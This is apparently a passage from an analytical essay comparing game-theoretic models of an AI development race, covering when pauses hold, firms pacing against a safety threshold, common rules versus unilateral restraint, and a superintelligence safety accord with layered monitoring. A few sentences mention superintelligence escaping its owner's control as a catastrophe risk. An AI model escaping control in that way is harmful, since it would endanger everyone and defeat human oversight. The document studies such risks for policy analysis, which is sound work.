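When c is 10, each country does better by accelerating, whatever its rival does. Both therefore accelerate and get 50, although both would get 60 if they stayed steady. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does best by defecting whatever the other does, but both would do better if neither defected.

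When c is 30, staying steady is the best reply to a steady rival, but accelerating is still the best reply to an accelerating one. The game now has two equilibria: both countries stay steady, or both accelerate. Abraham and colleagues call this a coordination game. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, call it a trust dilemma, because both countries prefer restraint but each will hold back only if it expects the other to.

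The game changes from one kind to the other when c passes (0.5 − x)(A − B), the amount a country adds to its expected prize by accelerating against a steady rival. In the example, this amount is 16. Root (2026) also concludes in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* that adding existential and systemic risks to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation.

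However large c is, a country facing an accelerating rival does better to accelerate too. One accelerating country is enough to impose all of c on both, so c cancels out of the comparison, as the catastrophe loss does in Tan's model. A country that holds back alone gives up 16 and is no safer. Abraham and colleagues note that the game would change if two accelerating countries created more danger than one. If c were 30 with one accelerating country and 50 with two, a country facing an accelerating rival would get 14 by staying steady and only 10 by accelerating.

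### When a lone pause reduces the danger

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model two states competing to build superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly every economically relevant field. Each state either races or pauses, which means halting temporarily to make its system as safe as possible. Only the winner's system can cause a catastrophe, and the risk is zero if the winner paused and 15 percent if it raced. A state that pauses can still win, so one state's restraint can make both states safer.

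The 15 percent figure is a judgement based on surveys of AI researchers. In one large survey, between 38 and 51 percent of respondents put the chance of outcomes about as bad as extinction at 10 percent or more.

Four other quantities complete the model:

- Δ is the capability gap, the frontrunner's lead over the laggard.
- W is the winner's advantage, from 0 to 1. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − W, so with a W of 1 the loser gets nothing.
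- C is the cost of a catastrophe relative to a safe win. If C is 3, a catastrophe is three times as bad as a safe win is good.
- σ is technological uncertainty. Roussel and colleagues describe it as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible, but in their formulas somebody always wins, and σ only sets how far luck decides who.

Let q be a state's chance of winning if both states make the same choice. For the frontrunner,

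q = 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ))

and the laggard has the remaining probability. At parity, q is one half for both. Racing against a pausing rival multiplies a state's odds of winning by e^B, where B is 0.15/σ. With a σ of 0.2, the odds rise by a factor of 2.1, so at parity a lone racer wins 68 percent of the time.

A state compares its expected payoff from pausing with its payoff from racing. Against a pausing rival, it does better to pause if

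C > W(1 − e^(−B))(1 − q)/0.15 − 1

and against a racing rival, it does better to pause if

C > 0.85W(e^B − 1)(1 − q)/0.15 − 1

Applying each formula to the frontrunner and to the laggard gives the paper's four thresholds. The factor (1 − q) appears because a state that would probably win anyway has less to gain by racing. The final −1 appears because the winner loses its prize as well as C in a catastrophe.

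At parity, with W = 1 and σ = 0.2, the threshold is 0.76 if the rival pauses and 2.16 if it races. These thresholds come from the following payoffs.

| C | Both pause | Race alone | Pause alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.526 | 0.270 | 0.350 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.475 | 0.219 | 0.275 |
| 1.5 | 0.500 | 0.424 | 0.168 | 0.200 |
| 3 | 0.500 | 0.272 | 0.015 | −0.025 |

Roussel and colleagues distinguish four situations:

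- In Preemption, both states race. At parity this happens if both have a C of 0.5, because racing pays better against either choice by the rival.
- In Trust, a joint pause and a joint race are both equilibria. Two states with a C of 1 or 1.5 are in this position.
- In Safe Harmony, both states pause whatever the other does, as two states with a C of 3 would.
- In Subversion, the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races.

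Subversion can arise even if both states fear the same loss. Suppose C is 1 for both, and the frontrunner would win 75 percent of the time if they made the same choice. The frontrunner pauses even against a racing rival, because its threshold for pausing is 0.58. The laggard's threshold is 1.64, so it races and wins 41 percent of the time. The risk of catastrophe is 6.2 percent.

Safe Harmony is impossible in Abraham and colleagues' basic model, where a lone pause does not improve safety. Here, a lone pause lowers the risk from 15 to 10.2 percent at parity, because the pausing state still wins 32 percent of the time and its system is safe. A state with a large enough C accepts a lower chance of winning in exchange for this reduction in risk.

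### When the two states fear different losses

Roussel and colleagues treat C as objective and the same for both states, and leave unequal beliefs about it to later work. Their formulas extend easily to that case because each state's thresholds contain only its own C. The results below come from this extension, not from their paper. They still assume parity, W = 1 and σ = 0.2, and also that each state knows how much the other fears a catastrophe.

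| C of the more worried state | C of the less worried state | Equilibrium | Catastrophe risk | More worried state's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | Both pause | 0% | 50% |
| 3 | 0.5 | Only the more worried state pauses | 10.2% | 32% |
| 1.5 | 1 | Both pause, or both race | 0% or 15% | 50% |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | Both race | 15% | 50% |

When C is 3 for the more worried state and 1 for the other, the more worried state is above both thresholds, so it always pauses. The less worried state would race if its rival raced, but it knows its rival will pause. It gets 0.500 by pausing and 0.475 by racing, so it pauses too. One state's greater fear removes the need to worry about each other's intentions, which both states would have to do if they each had a C of 1.

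If a catastrophe means a loss of 3 for the more worried state and 0.5 for the less worried one, the less worried state races, because a 68 percent chance of winning outweighs the added risk for it. The more worried state still pauses, because its expected payoff is 0.015 if it pauses and −0.025 if it races.

When one state considers a catastrophe 1.5 times as bad as victory would be good, and the other considers it only 0.5 times as bad, the less worried state again races whatever its rival does. The more worried state would willingly join a mutual pause, but it races too, because pausing alone would give it a payoff of 0.168 and racing gives it 0.200.

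At parity, a joint pause is possible only if both states have a C above 0.76. If at least one of them also has a C above 2.16, a joint pause is the only equilibrium. The average level of concern is therefore a poor guide to whether the states will pause. C values of 3 and 0.5 average 1.75 and leave a risk of 10.2 percent, while values of 2.2 and 0.8 average only 1.5 but lead to a joint pause.

Rising concern in some countries would not produce a joint pause if the other superpower's C stayed below the lower threshold. This weakens Roussel and colleagues' argument that a moratorium may be closer than people assume. They cite expert statements, polls of Americans and new government safety institutes as signs that the perceived cost has risen since 2023.

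The two states may still be able to make a deal. When the costs are 3 and 0.5, the less worried state would lose only 0.026 by pausing, and the more worried state would gain 0.485. A modest payment to the less worried state, or a modest expected penalty for racing, would change the outcome. Katzke and Futerman describe one possible penalty, which is that a superintelligence project could provoke a pre-emptive cyber or conventional attack on data centres or chip factories. A government that worries little about losing control of AI may still fear such an attack. Relying on this threat would be dangerous, though, and Katzke and Futerman count war among the main risks of a race.

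The outcome also depends on which state is ahead. In the earlier example, the frontrunner would win 75 percent of the time. Suppose one state has a C of 2 and the other a C of 1. If the laggard is more worried, both pause. If the frontrunner is more worried, it pauses but the laggard races, and the risk is 6.2 percent. Low concern is less dangerous in the frontrunner because the frontrunner has less to gain from skimping on safety.

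These outcomes depend heavily on σ, which nobody has measured. The table below gives the thresholds at parity for the three settings that Roussel and colleagues chart.

| W | σ | Pause against a pausing rival if C is above | Pause against a racing rival if C is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.76 | 2.16 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.59 | 8.86 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.81 | 5.91 |

With a W of 1 and a σ of 0.1, racing has more effect on who wins, and states with costs of 3 and 1 both race instead of both pausing. The less worried state now races whatever its rival does, and the more worried one no longer pauses alone. If the winner's advantage then falls to 0.7, the two states again face a problem of trust.

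A rival may also fear catastrophe less because it thinks one less likely, rather than less harmful. The model handles this poorly because the same 15 percent sets both the risk from racing and the racer's extra speed. The two can be separated by changing the perceived risk while holding the speed gain fixed. At parity with a σ of 0.2, a state that believed racing carried a 5 percent risk would then match a rival's pause only if its C were above 4.3.

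### How much trust a joint pause needs

Where both a joint pause and a joint race are equilibria, a state must judge how likely its rival is to pause. The confidence it needs depends on two losses. One is what it would lose by pausing alone instead of racing alongside its rival, and the other is what it would lose by breaking a joint pause. It should pause if the probability that its rival pauses is above

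(loss from pausing alone) / (loss from pausing alone + loss from breaking a joint pause)

In Roussel and colleagues' model, these losses are 0.056 and 0.025 when C is 1, so a state needs to be about 70 percent confident. When C is 1.5, it needs to be only 30 percent confident. A less worried state with a C of 1 is therefore harder to reassure than a rival with a C of 1.5.

Katzke and Futerman argue that states need less trust than sceptics assume. They start from the premise that makes racing attractive, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. They conclude that the winner of a race would face three dangers. A system that could defeat a superpower's armed forces could also destroy its owner if it escaped control. Rivals would have reason to attack the project before it was finished. Even a controlled system would give the few people in charge of it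 enough power to end democracy at home.

Katzke and Futerman illustrate the resulting trust dilemma with an example in which each state gets 10 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Read in the usual order, their printed table swaps the 2 and the 0, but the text makes the intended meaning clear. With these payoffs, a state should cooperate if it is more than 11 percent confident that its rival will. They conclude that verification could be far from perfect and still work.

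In another example from the same paper, the United States needs very strong assurance of China's restraint before it will hold back. It is close to building superintelligence and sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it sees a 20 percent chance that China will build superintelligence, and it considers Chinese dominance as bad as a loss of control, so it builds. It would hold back only if it were more than 90 percent confident that China would do the same. Whether weak verification is enough therefore depends on how bad a state considers defeat compared with catastrophe.

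*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an August 2026 post on the forum LessWrong by a philosophy teacher, makes a similar case with simpler payoffs. If neither side builds superintelligence, both get zero. If only one builds it, that side always wins, but its system may escape control and cause "doom" for everyone. Breaking a joint pause is worthwhile only if the chance of a safe victory times its value exceeds the chance of doom times its harm. If doom is nine times as bad as victory is good, the game stops being a prisoner's dilemma once the probability of doom passes 10 percent.

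*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* answers Hunter Ash, a commentator who wrote that deterrence would fail unless the probability of doom were well above 50 percent. On the post's assumptions, 50 percent is the right threshold only if doom is no worse than victory is good. Ash also argued that a side that holds back cannot retaliate once its rival switches on a safe system. The post replies that fear of losing never turns the trust game back into a prisoner's dilemma, because the decision to break a joint pause depends only on victory and doom.

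The more a state fears losing, the more confident it must still be in its rival's restraint before it pauses. Suppose the probability of doom is 15 percent and doom is nine times as bad as victory is good. If defeat is as bad as victory is good, a state must be at least 63 percent confident that its rival will hold back for pausing to be the better choice. If defeat is three times as bad, it must be at least 77 percent confident.

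The post's threshold is stricter than Roussel and colleagues'. At the same 15 percent risk, it equals a C of 2.33 on their scale, compared with their 0.76. The whole difference comes from the post's assumption that a lone builder is certain to win. If a state that races alone wins only 68 percent of the time, racing is less tempting, so a state that fears catastrophe less will keep to a pause.

The dispute over whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma is therefore mostly about how large the feared cost is compared with the advantage of being first. Abraham and colleagues put the prisoner's dilemma in their title, but their model produces it only when the cost is comparatively small. They and their critics agree that two rational states could keep a pause if the cost is high enough. If one state sees a low cost and the other a high one, Abraham and colleagues' model predicts that both will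 accelerate. With costs of 30 and 10 in the earlier example, the country that sees a cost of 10 accelerates whatever the other does, so the other accelerates too.

### Whether a pause would last

The most direct objection to a pause is that someone will break it. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who argued in 2024 that arms control would be extremely unstable around the arrival of superintelligence. Because a few months' lead could be permanent, each side would be tempted to sprint for it and would fear that the other was about to do the same, a problem he called "breakout".

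Abraham and colleagues' repeated version of their game helps show when he would be right. In each round, AGI arrives with a fixed probability, and if it doesn't, the countries choose again. Suppose both stay steady until one accelerates, and then both accelerate for good. Suppose also that c is 10, the low-cost case in which a single round is a prisoner's dilemma, and that returns from AI before AGI don't depend on what the countries do.

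If AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in each round, a country that breaks the agreement has a 10 percent chance of getting 66 before its rival reacts. Otherwise it faces a joint race worth 50. On average it gets 51.6, less than the 60 it would get by keeping the agreement. Breaking the agreement is better only if the chance of AGI arriving before the rival reacts is above 62.5 percent.

That chance is probably low in the early stages and could become high if AI began to improve itself very quickly, so a pause that starts early is easier to keep than one that starts when both states are close to superintelligence. The model holds the probability of arrival constant, and Abraham and colleagues note that a changing probability would affect the countries' incentives.

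Each state can react quickly only if it can see what the other is doing. Sceptics doubt this is possible, and Ash thinks a treaty would be nearly impossible to enforce. Katzke and Futerman draw on research by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who found that arms control is rare largely because inspections thorough enough to prove compliance can also expose military secrets. Later work by Vaynman and Tristan Volpe suggests that agreements are easiest when inspectors can tell military uses from civilian ones and when the technology is not widely used across the economy and the armed forces.

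Katzke and Futerman think that AI in general fails both tests but that a superintelligence project would pass them, because it would need enormous data centres that other countries could observe from outside. But they say control would be harder if developers could spread training across many sites or if better algorithms greatly reduced the computing power needed. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* adds that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that measurements of its capabilities are imprecise. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on a proposed treaty, notes that governments have adopted similar measures before, such as the Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer. It acknowledges that earlier agreements had flaws and that the proposed treaty would not be easy.

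Better verification would help two states with costs of 1.5 and 1, because both want a joint pause but doubt each other. It would not by itself help states with costs of 3 and 0.5, because the less worried state would race openly and its rival already knows that. Getting the less worried state to pause would take a payment, a penalty or a change of mind.

Tan instead objects that Abraham and colleagues describe the choice before a race begins, when the states can still decide whether to cooperate. He says his own model describes a race already under way, in which each state assumes its rival will accelerate. Abraham and colleagues' basic model also favours accelerating in that case.

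The remaining disagreement is whether two states that are already racing can stop together. Tan thinks voluntary pause agreements are unlikely to work because they leave the payoffs unchanged. This objection is strong in a prisoner's dilemma, but in a trust game the payoffs already favour a joint pause, so an agreement only has to change what each state expects the other to do. Katzke and Futerman suggest that one state could credibly promise to hold back if the other does.

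It is also unclear whether both superpowers are in the race Tan describes. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, published in October 2026, argues that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. If that is right, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's warning that expecting a race can cause one still applies.

If the rival is certain to race, a state that is very worried about catastrophe chooses whether to pause based on whether it could still win after pausing. A state that pauses can still win in Roussel and colleagues' model, but not in Tan's.

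## Slowing down over time: one cautious developer compared with a rule for all

In Abraham and colleagues' repeated game, fear of setting off a race can keep both countries at a steady pace. Real developers can choose among more than two speeds and switch at any time, but without a binding rule, restraint still requires every developer to see enough danger.

### Two firms and a moving safety threshold

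*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by Fudenberg and Koh, models two identical firms. Each firm's speed can range from zero (pausing) to one (racing), and its capability is the sum of its past speeds, so a year of racing adds one unit. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and the readiness of institutions, rises at a fixed speed g between zero and one, and neither firm can change it.

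There is no danger while the more capable firm stays at or below the threshold. Once that firm goes above it, a catastrophe may happen at any time and permanently end both firms' profits. The rate at which a catastrophe arrives, called the hazard, depends only on how far the more capable firm is above the threshold. Pausing doesn't remove the hazard immediately, because existing systems stay dangerous until safety catches up with them.

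Each unit of a firm's own capability raises its profit at a rate α, and each unit of its rival's capability lowers that profit at a smaller rate β. Suppose α is 20 percent, β is 10 percent, g is one half, and firms discount the future at 15 percent a year. Suppose also that the hazard is the same at any distance above the threshold.

When both firms pace, they advance along the threshold at speed g. Each develops half a unit less per year than it would by racing, which costs it 10 percent a year in profit growth. It gets 5 percent back because its rival slows too, so the net cost is 5 percent. A firm that slows alone loses the full 10 percent. The table shows the value of each course in years of current profit.

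| Hazard above the threshold, per year | Both pace | Both race | Leader paces, distant rival races | Possible equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10.0 | 14.3 | 6.7 | Racing only |
| 7% | 10.0 | 8.3 | 6.7 | Racing or pacing |
| 12% | 10.0 | 5.9 | 6.7 | Pacing only |

At a hazard of 2 percent, pacing cannot last, because a firm that races forever gets at least 14.3 whatever its rival does, which is more than it would get from pacing.

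At 7 percent, both firms prefer pacing, and each will pace if it expects the other to race after any breach. But a firm that expects its rival to race regardless does better by racing too, so a race can also continue.

At a hazard of 12 percent, a firm in the lead would slow down even if the rival behind it kept racing, because avoiding the hazard is worth more to it than the ground it loses. Racing forever is then no longer a credible plan. In general, pacing becomes possible when the hazard reaches (1 − g)(α − β), and racing stops being an equilibrium when the hazard passes (1 − g)α. If the hazard rises with distance, Fudenberg and Koh replace it with the constant hazard that would give racing the same value.

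The last region is less reassuring if two firms are exactly level and both racing. Neither can then lower the hazard by slowing down, because the other still sets the frontier. Fudenberg and Koh rule out this race by requiring each firm's plan to make sense after any history, including one in which it has pulled ahead. When they drop that requirement in another version of their model, joint racing is an equilibrium at any hazard.

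Firms can also slow down too late. Two level firms that are already above the threshold would have to pause until safety catches up, earning less and facing the hazard in the meantime. They will wait up to about 1.7 years in the 7 percent case and up to 3.9 years in the 12 percent case. If safety would take longer than that to catch up, they keep racing.

Faster safety progress makes pacing easier to sustain because firms give up less speed. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the two cutoffs fall from 5 and 10 percent to 2 and 4 percent. But if the hazard grows steadily with the firms' lead over safety, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can, because that lead then grows only slowly.

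A firm that discounts the future more heavily has more reason to race, but only if the hazard rises with the distance covered in the race. The worst danger then comes late, and an impatient firm gives it little weight.

### What rivals cannot see

Firms usually develop a model internally before they release it. Fudenberg and Koh add this as a fixed lag during which a new capability earns nothing, creates no risk and is invisible to the rival. A firm that breaks an agreement to pace can race unnoticed until the lag has passed. By the time its rival finds out, the firm has a lead the rival cannot close.

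In the example, a hazard of 5.5 percent sustains pacing only if the lag is at most about one year. At 6 percent the limit is 2.1 years, at 7 percent it is 4.7 years, and at 10 percent or more there is no limit. These limits seem long because the example's rates are low. If every rate, including the hazard, were ten times higher, the limits would be ten times shorter, and 2.1 years would become about eleven weeks. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could gain by committing to reveal internal progress, for instance to an evaluator such as METR working inside the company.

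More transparency does not always help. In the earlier *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh assume that a firm that stops can never restart, and that its rival learns of the stop only after a random delay. If detection is very slow, racing until disaster becomes self-enforcing. Each firm is also unsure whether its rival is a type that never stops. When trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. When trust is intermediate, the firms may stop immediately or race until disaster, and when it is high, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. At intermediate trust, somewhat faster detection can destroy the equilibrium in which both stop early, because each firm loses less by waiting for the other to stop first. Much faster detection restores that equilibrium.

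### If one firm is worried and the other is not

In one extension of *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh let firms' profits differ. If the hazard is not too high, permanent pacing is then possible exactly when each firm prefers it to joint racing. The paper does not cover firms with different beliefs about the hazard, so what follows is an inference from that result.

Suppose firm A believes the hazard is 3 percent a year and firm B believes it is 9 percent. If both believed the average, 6 percent, that would be enough for them to pace. But A values racing at 12.5 and pacing at 10, so it races. B prefers pacing, which it values at 10 against 7.1 for racing, but it cannot reduce the hazard by slowing down while A races, so it races too. The less worried firm decides the outcome, as the less worried state often does in the models of pausing.

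Little would change if B were more afraid. If B estimated the hazard at 14 percent and was ahead, it would hold to the threshold while A closed the gap at half a unit a year. At that rate, a lead worth one year of full-speed work would last two years, after which A would set the frontier.

If A's estimate rose to 6 percent, pacing would become possible no matter how worried B was. A would hold back because it would expect B to race if A raced. This threat is credible even if B is very worried, because a firm that is behind doesn't add to the hazard by racing.

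Faster safety progress would also lead A to prefer pacing, even if its views stayed the same. If safety advanced at a speed of 0.8 instead of 0.5, A would value pacing at 14.3, more than the 12.5 it expects from racing.

The firms may not know each other's beliefs. A firm that sees almost no danger would act much like the type in *Racing to Ruin* that never stops. A worried firm that suspects its rival sees little danger may therefore race, even when both would have been willing to stop.

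### What a month of delay is worth

Gan quantifies the difference between restraint by one company and a common rule. The model covers a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human experts in every field. Three identical companies each put a fixed share of their compute into capability research throughout. If that share is 50 percent, the period lasts 18 months and the probability of catastrophe is 75 percent. Both figures come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan treats them as illustrative, not as estimates.

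Safety knowledge accumulates with time, so a slower company is better prepared when it reaches each level of capability. But it also spends longer at each level, and using a system that capable is dangerous in itself. Gan calls the net reduction in hazard from one more month of delay "the value of a month." A value of 1 percent means the month raises the probability of survival by about 1 percent of what it would otherwise be.

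Suppose one company delays by a month. Its system accounts for only a third of the industry's hazard, so the delay reduces that hazard by a third of the value of a month. The company loses 0.25 percent of its expected payoff to discounting and another 2.5 percent to worse odds of winning the prize. It therefore accepts the delay only if a third of the value of a month is above 2.75 percent, so the full value must be above 8.25 percent.

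A common rule delays all three companies together. The whole reduction in hazard counts, nobody's odds change, and the only cost is the 0.25 percent from discounting. Gan's formula for the racing company's hurdle is

N·r + (N − 1)·κ·π

where N is the number of companies, r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much a month's head start improves a company's odds, and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value. In the example this is 3 × 0.25 plus 2 × 7.5 × 0.5, in percent. Discounting on its own supplies 0.25 points of the total, the hazard externality 0.5 and the contest 7.5.

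The table shows what happens if one or both of the last two forces disappear.

| | Value a month must reach | Compute for research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 8.25% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Contest, but no hazard externality | 2.75% | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Hazard externality, but no contest | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |

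If the rule also raised safety research from 5 to 25 percent of compute, the probability would fall to 4.1 percent.

The rule in the last row would be very strict, because a research share of 0.06 percent is close to a halt at first. The period ends after 69 months only because compute doubles every six months, so by then the same share provides nearly 3,000 times as much computing as at the start. A milder rule that may delay arrival by at most 12 months achieves much less. The best research share is then 7.7 percent, and the probability of catastrophe is still 47 percent.

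### How much of the race the contest explains

The contest's share of the difference in catastrophe risk between racing and the common rule depends on whether it is removed before or after the hazard externality. Removing the contest first lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 12 percent, which is 91 percent of the difference. Removing the hazard externality first lowers the probability to 33 percent, and removing the contest then accounts for only 39 percent of the difference.

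The order matters because the two forces multiply each other. A company that counts only a third of its hazard needs three times as large a reduction in that hazard to justify any given sacrifice, including lower odds of winning the contest. Gan therefore reports both orders and their average, and repeats the exercise with a 25 percent probability of catastrophe at full speed.

| Probability of catastrophe under racing | Probability under the common rule | Contest's share, removed first | Contest's share, removed second | Average |
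|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 5.8% | 91% | 39% | 65% |
| 25% | 3.8% | 69% | 20% | 44% |

At the lower danger, the hazard externality explains more of the difference on average than the contest does.

None of these shares is a measurement of the real industry. Gan assumed that racing companies spend half their compute on research, then set the contest's strength to produce that result. The contest therefore accounts for whatever research spending the other motives do not.

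The method fails in several plausible cases. If full-speed development carries a probability of catastrophe below about 11.8 percent, no strength of contest gives a race at 50 percent, because discounting and the hazard externality alone push companies past that level. The median answers in surveys of AI researchers, 5 to 10 percent, are below that limit. Gan reasonably argues that the probability for a full-speed takeoff should be higher than these general estimates, but nobody knows how much higher.

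The calibration also fails if the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months, because the danger per month is then so high that getting through the period faster greatly reduces exposure. Median forecasts from the AI Futures Project for the length of this period run from 9 to 18 months, so the calibration fails for part of the likely range. If the contest instead keeps its original strength, companies race at the maximum research share of 95 percent when takeoff lasts 9 or 12 months, and the probability of catastrophe is 77 to 79 percent.

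All of these results also depend on safety research making AI safer over time. If it didn't, delay would only prolong exposure to the risk. Racing companies would not slow down, and a common rule would not require them to.

### One company slows down alone

Gan holds one company to a lower research share and finds the best responses of the other two, which started at 50 percent.

| Restrained company's research share | Each rival's share | Probability of catastrophe | Probability if the same share binds all three | Part of the rule's benefit achieved |
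|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |

Most of the benefit comes from the restrained company's own system. If it slowed to 0.06 percent and its rivals stayed at 50 percent, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 to about 61 percent. The rivals' response lowers it by only another 4 points.

The rivals slow only partway because they are still racing each other. With the third company far behind, each rival has an almost even chance of winning the prize, so it has more to lose in a catastrophe. A month's head start is worth about 2.3 percent of its expected payoff instead of 2.5 percent. But each rival still counts only a third of the industry's hazard, so its hurdle falls only from 8.25 to about 7.5 percent.

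The direction of the rivals' response is also uncertain. In the baseline, a small step back by one company has no effect on its rivals. If the prize were smaller relative to what each company would keep anyway, the rivals would speed up. This is because the contest becomes closer to an even match between two when one competitor falls back, so a head start changes the odds more, and a smaller prize does less to make the rivals cautious.

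Even 27 percent may be too optimistic, because Gan assumes that each company's system adds separately to the hazard. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, only the most advanced system affects the hazard, so a company that slows down while equally capable rivals keep racing does not reduce it.

Gan concludes that a voluntary pledge by all three companies would not hold. At the research share set by the common rule, a company that secretly arrived a month sooner would gain 2.75 percent from earlier arrival and better odds, and would count only 0.08 percent of added hazard. However, the companies in this model set their research shares once and never react to a breach. Gan lists this among the model's limits, and Fudenberg and Koh add such reactions.

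Gan's baseline danger, a 75 percent probability over 18 months, is an average hazard of about 92 percent a year. At that hazard, if safety advanced at half of full speed, Fudenberg and Koh's two firms could pace unless racing together would multiply their profits more than sixfold each year. This rough comparison suggests that companies might manage without a binding rule if they faced that danger, believed it and could clearly see what the others were doing. The case for a binding rule is stronger if the danger is smaller, if companies disagree about it or if they can hide what they are doing.

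Gan's companies all see the same danger, but we can infer from the results roughly how a rule would work among companies that disagree. A company that believes in the 75 percent case would want a rule that stretched takeoff to 69 months. One that believes in the 25 percent case would choose a research share of 0.72 percent, which gives a takeoff of about 48 months. Even a company that put the danger at 5 percent would want the industry to go slower than it does in the race, because it would gain 0.31 percent and lose 0.25 percent from a month's delay by all companies.

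In Gan's model, these companies would all want a rule but would disagree about how slow to go. Fudenberg and Koh's unworried firm wants no rule, because slowing down reduces its profit growth year after year. Gan's model leaves out revenue during the takeoff period, so the only drawback of delay is that the final payoff is discounted more.

### Publishing every finding

Open source would also slow the companies down in Gan's model. If every company publishes its capability findings immediately, all three work from one shared frontier and none can get ahead, so the contest disappears. Extra research by one company also brings forward the shared arrival date and raises the shared hazard, each by a third as much as the same increase by all three would. The company therefore weighs benefit and hazard in the same proportion as under a common rule, which removes the hazard externality too. The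 companies' average research share settles at the same 0.06 percent.

Real releases fall short of this ideal. A company that publishes late keeps a head start until it does, and private research outside the shared frontier gives it a reason to speed up again. Published findings also reach foreign rivals, and the model leaves this out. Because Gan treats the danger as AI that escapes its developers' control, the result doesn't cover people who use published capabilities to do harm. The result is best read as an explanation of why companies race, not as a recommendation to release everything.

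Fudenberg and Koh suggest showing rivals how capable an unreleased model is. This discloses much less than publishing how to build it, and it lets rivals detect a breach without helping them catch up.

### The White House Accord

According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence sets out four layers of control: internal monitoring of models' capabilities and alignment, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an independent external auditor and an independent board committee. President Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no new regulatory requirements.

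The administration and the companies have since added deadlines. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the companies agreed to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by January 31, 2027. None of the deadlines concerns the speed of development.

In Gan's model, an agreement of this kind does not slow the race, because each company still gains as much as before from arriving early. But it can make the race safer by raising safety effort. If every company put 25 percent of its compute into safety instead of 5 percent, the probability of catastrophe under racing would fall from 75 to 53.6 percent. However, development would also speed up, as the companies would raise their research share from 50 to 75 percent.

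The same thing happens if audits make safety research more productive. If the companies kept their old speed, a 25 percent rise in its productivity would lower the probability of catastrophe to 63 percent. But they would respond by racing harder, which would bring the probability back up to 66 percent.

Gan does not model how well the monitoring works, or that an auditor could find a serious fault and delay a release. The audits could also help by letting rivals see capabilities before release, as Fudenberg and Koh describe. But the accord does not require companies to publish the results, and it sets no agreed pace for an auditor to check.

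The accord mentions that the four layers could be turned into law, which would make them binding but would not limit the speed of development. A speed limit would raise an antitrust problem, because competitors would be agreeing to hold back development. Gan suggests that competition authorities should distinguish common standards for research speed and safety from agreements on prices or output, but does not claim that an antitrust exemption would be harmless.

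## Judging welfare when the actors disagree about the risk

To say whether a race, a pause or a speed limit is best for everyone, a planner has to decide how likely a catastrophe is. The benchmarks used so far avoid this problem by using a single set of probabilities, although Tan's planner counts both states' losses and Gan's counts only the companies' joint payoff. If the actors disagree, the planner must either choose among their estimates or look for a judgement that holds under all of them.

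### A second actor in Jones's model

Jones's lone society, with log utility, 10 percent growth and a 1 percent yearly risk of extinction, uses AI for 40 years. The calculation below, which is not in Jones's paper, adds a second actor of the same size. Each actor's AI raises only its own consumption, but each year of use by either adds a 1 percent risk of extinction for both. If actor 1 uses AI for T₁ years and actor 2 for T₂ years, actor 1 expects

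e^(−0.01(T₁ + T₂)) × (6 + 0.1·T₁)

The first factor is the chance that everyone survives. The second is actor 1's wellbeing if they do, which starts at 6 and rises by 0.1 with each year of growth. Actor 2's choice multiplies the expression by a constant, so it doesn't change which T₁ maximizes it. Each actor therefore chooses 40 years, whatever the other does.

| Who uses AI for 40 years | Chance of survival | Actor 1 expects | Actor 2 expects | Total |
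|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 100% | 6.0 | 6.0 | 12.0 |
| Only actor 1 | 67% | 6.7 | 4.0 | 10.7 |
| Both | 45% | 4.5 | 4.5 | 9.0 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, and both actors end up worse off than if AI had never existed. A planner who counted both would choose no AI use. The first year of use adds 0.1 to one actor's wellbeing, but a 1 percent risk to two actors with a wellbeing of 6 each lowers their combined expected wellbeing by 0.12. The planner would start using AI only if the yearly risk were below 0.83 percent, half the limit for a lone actor.

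Greater risk aversion reduces the damage but does not remove it. With a θ of 2, each actor stops after 4.5 years, the combined risk of extinction is 8.6 percent, and each expects 5.8 instead of 6.

The result depends on growth staying with the actor that runs the AI. If each year of use also gave the other actor more than a fifth of the same growth, the planner would want some AI use. If all the growth were shared, the conflict would disappear, and the two actors would stop after a combined 40 years of use.

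Now suppose that actor 2 believes the yearly risk is 2 percent. It abstains, because at that risk even a lone actor would never start. Actor 1 still believes the risk is 1 percent and uses AI for 40 years. Afterwards, actor 1 thinks the chance of surviving the risk they both faced was 67 percent, and actor 2 thinks it was 45 percent.

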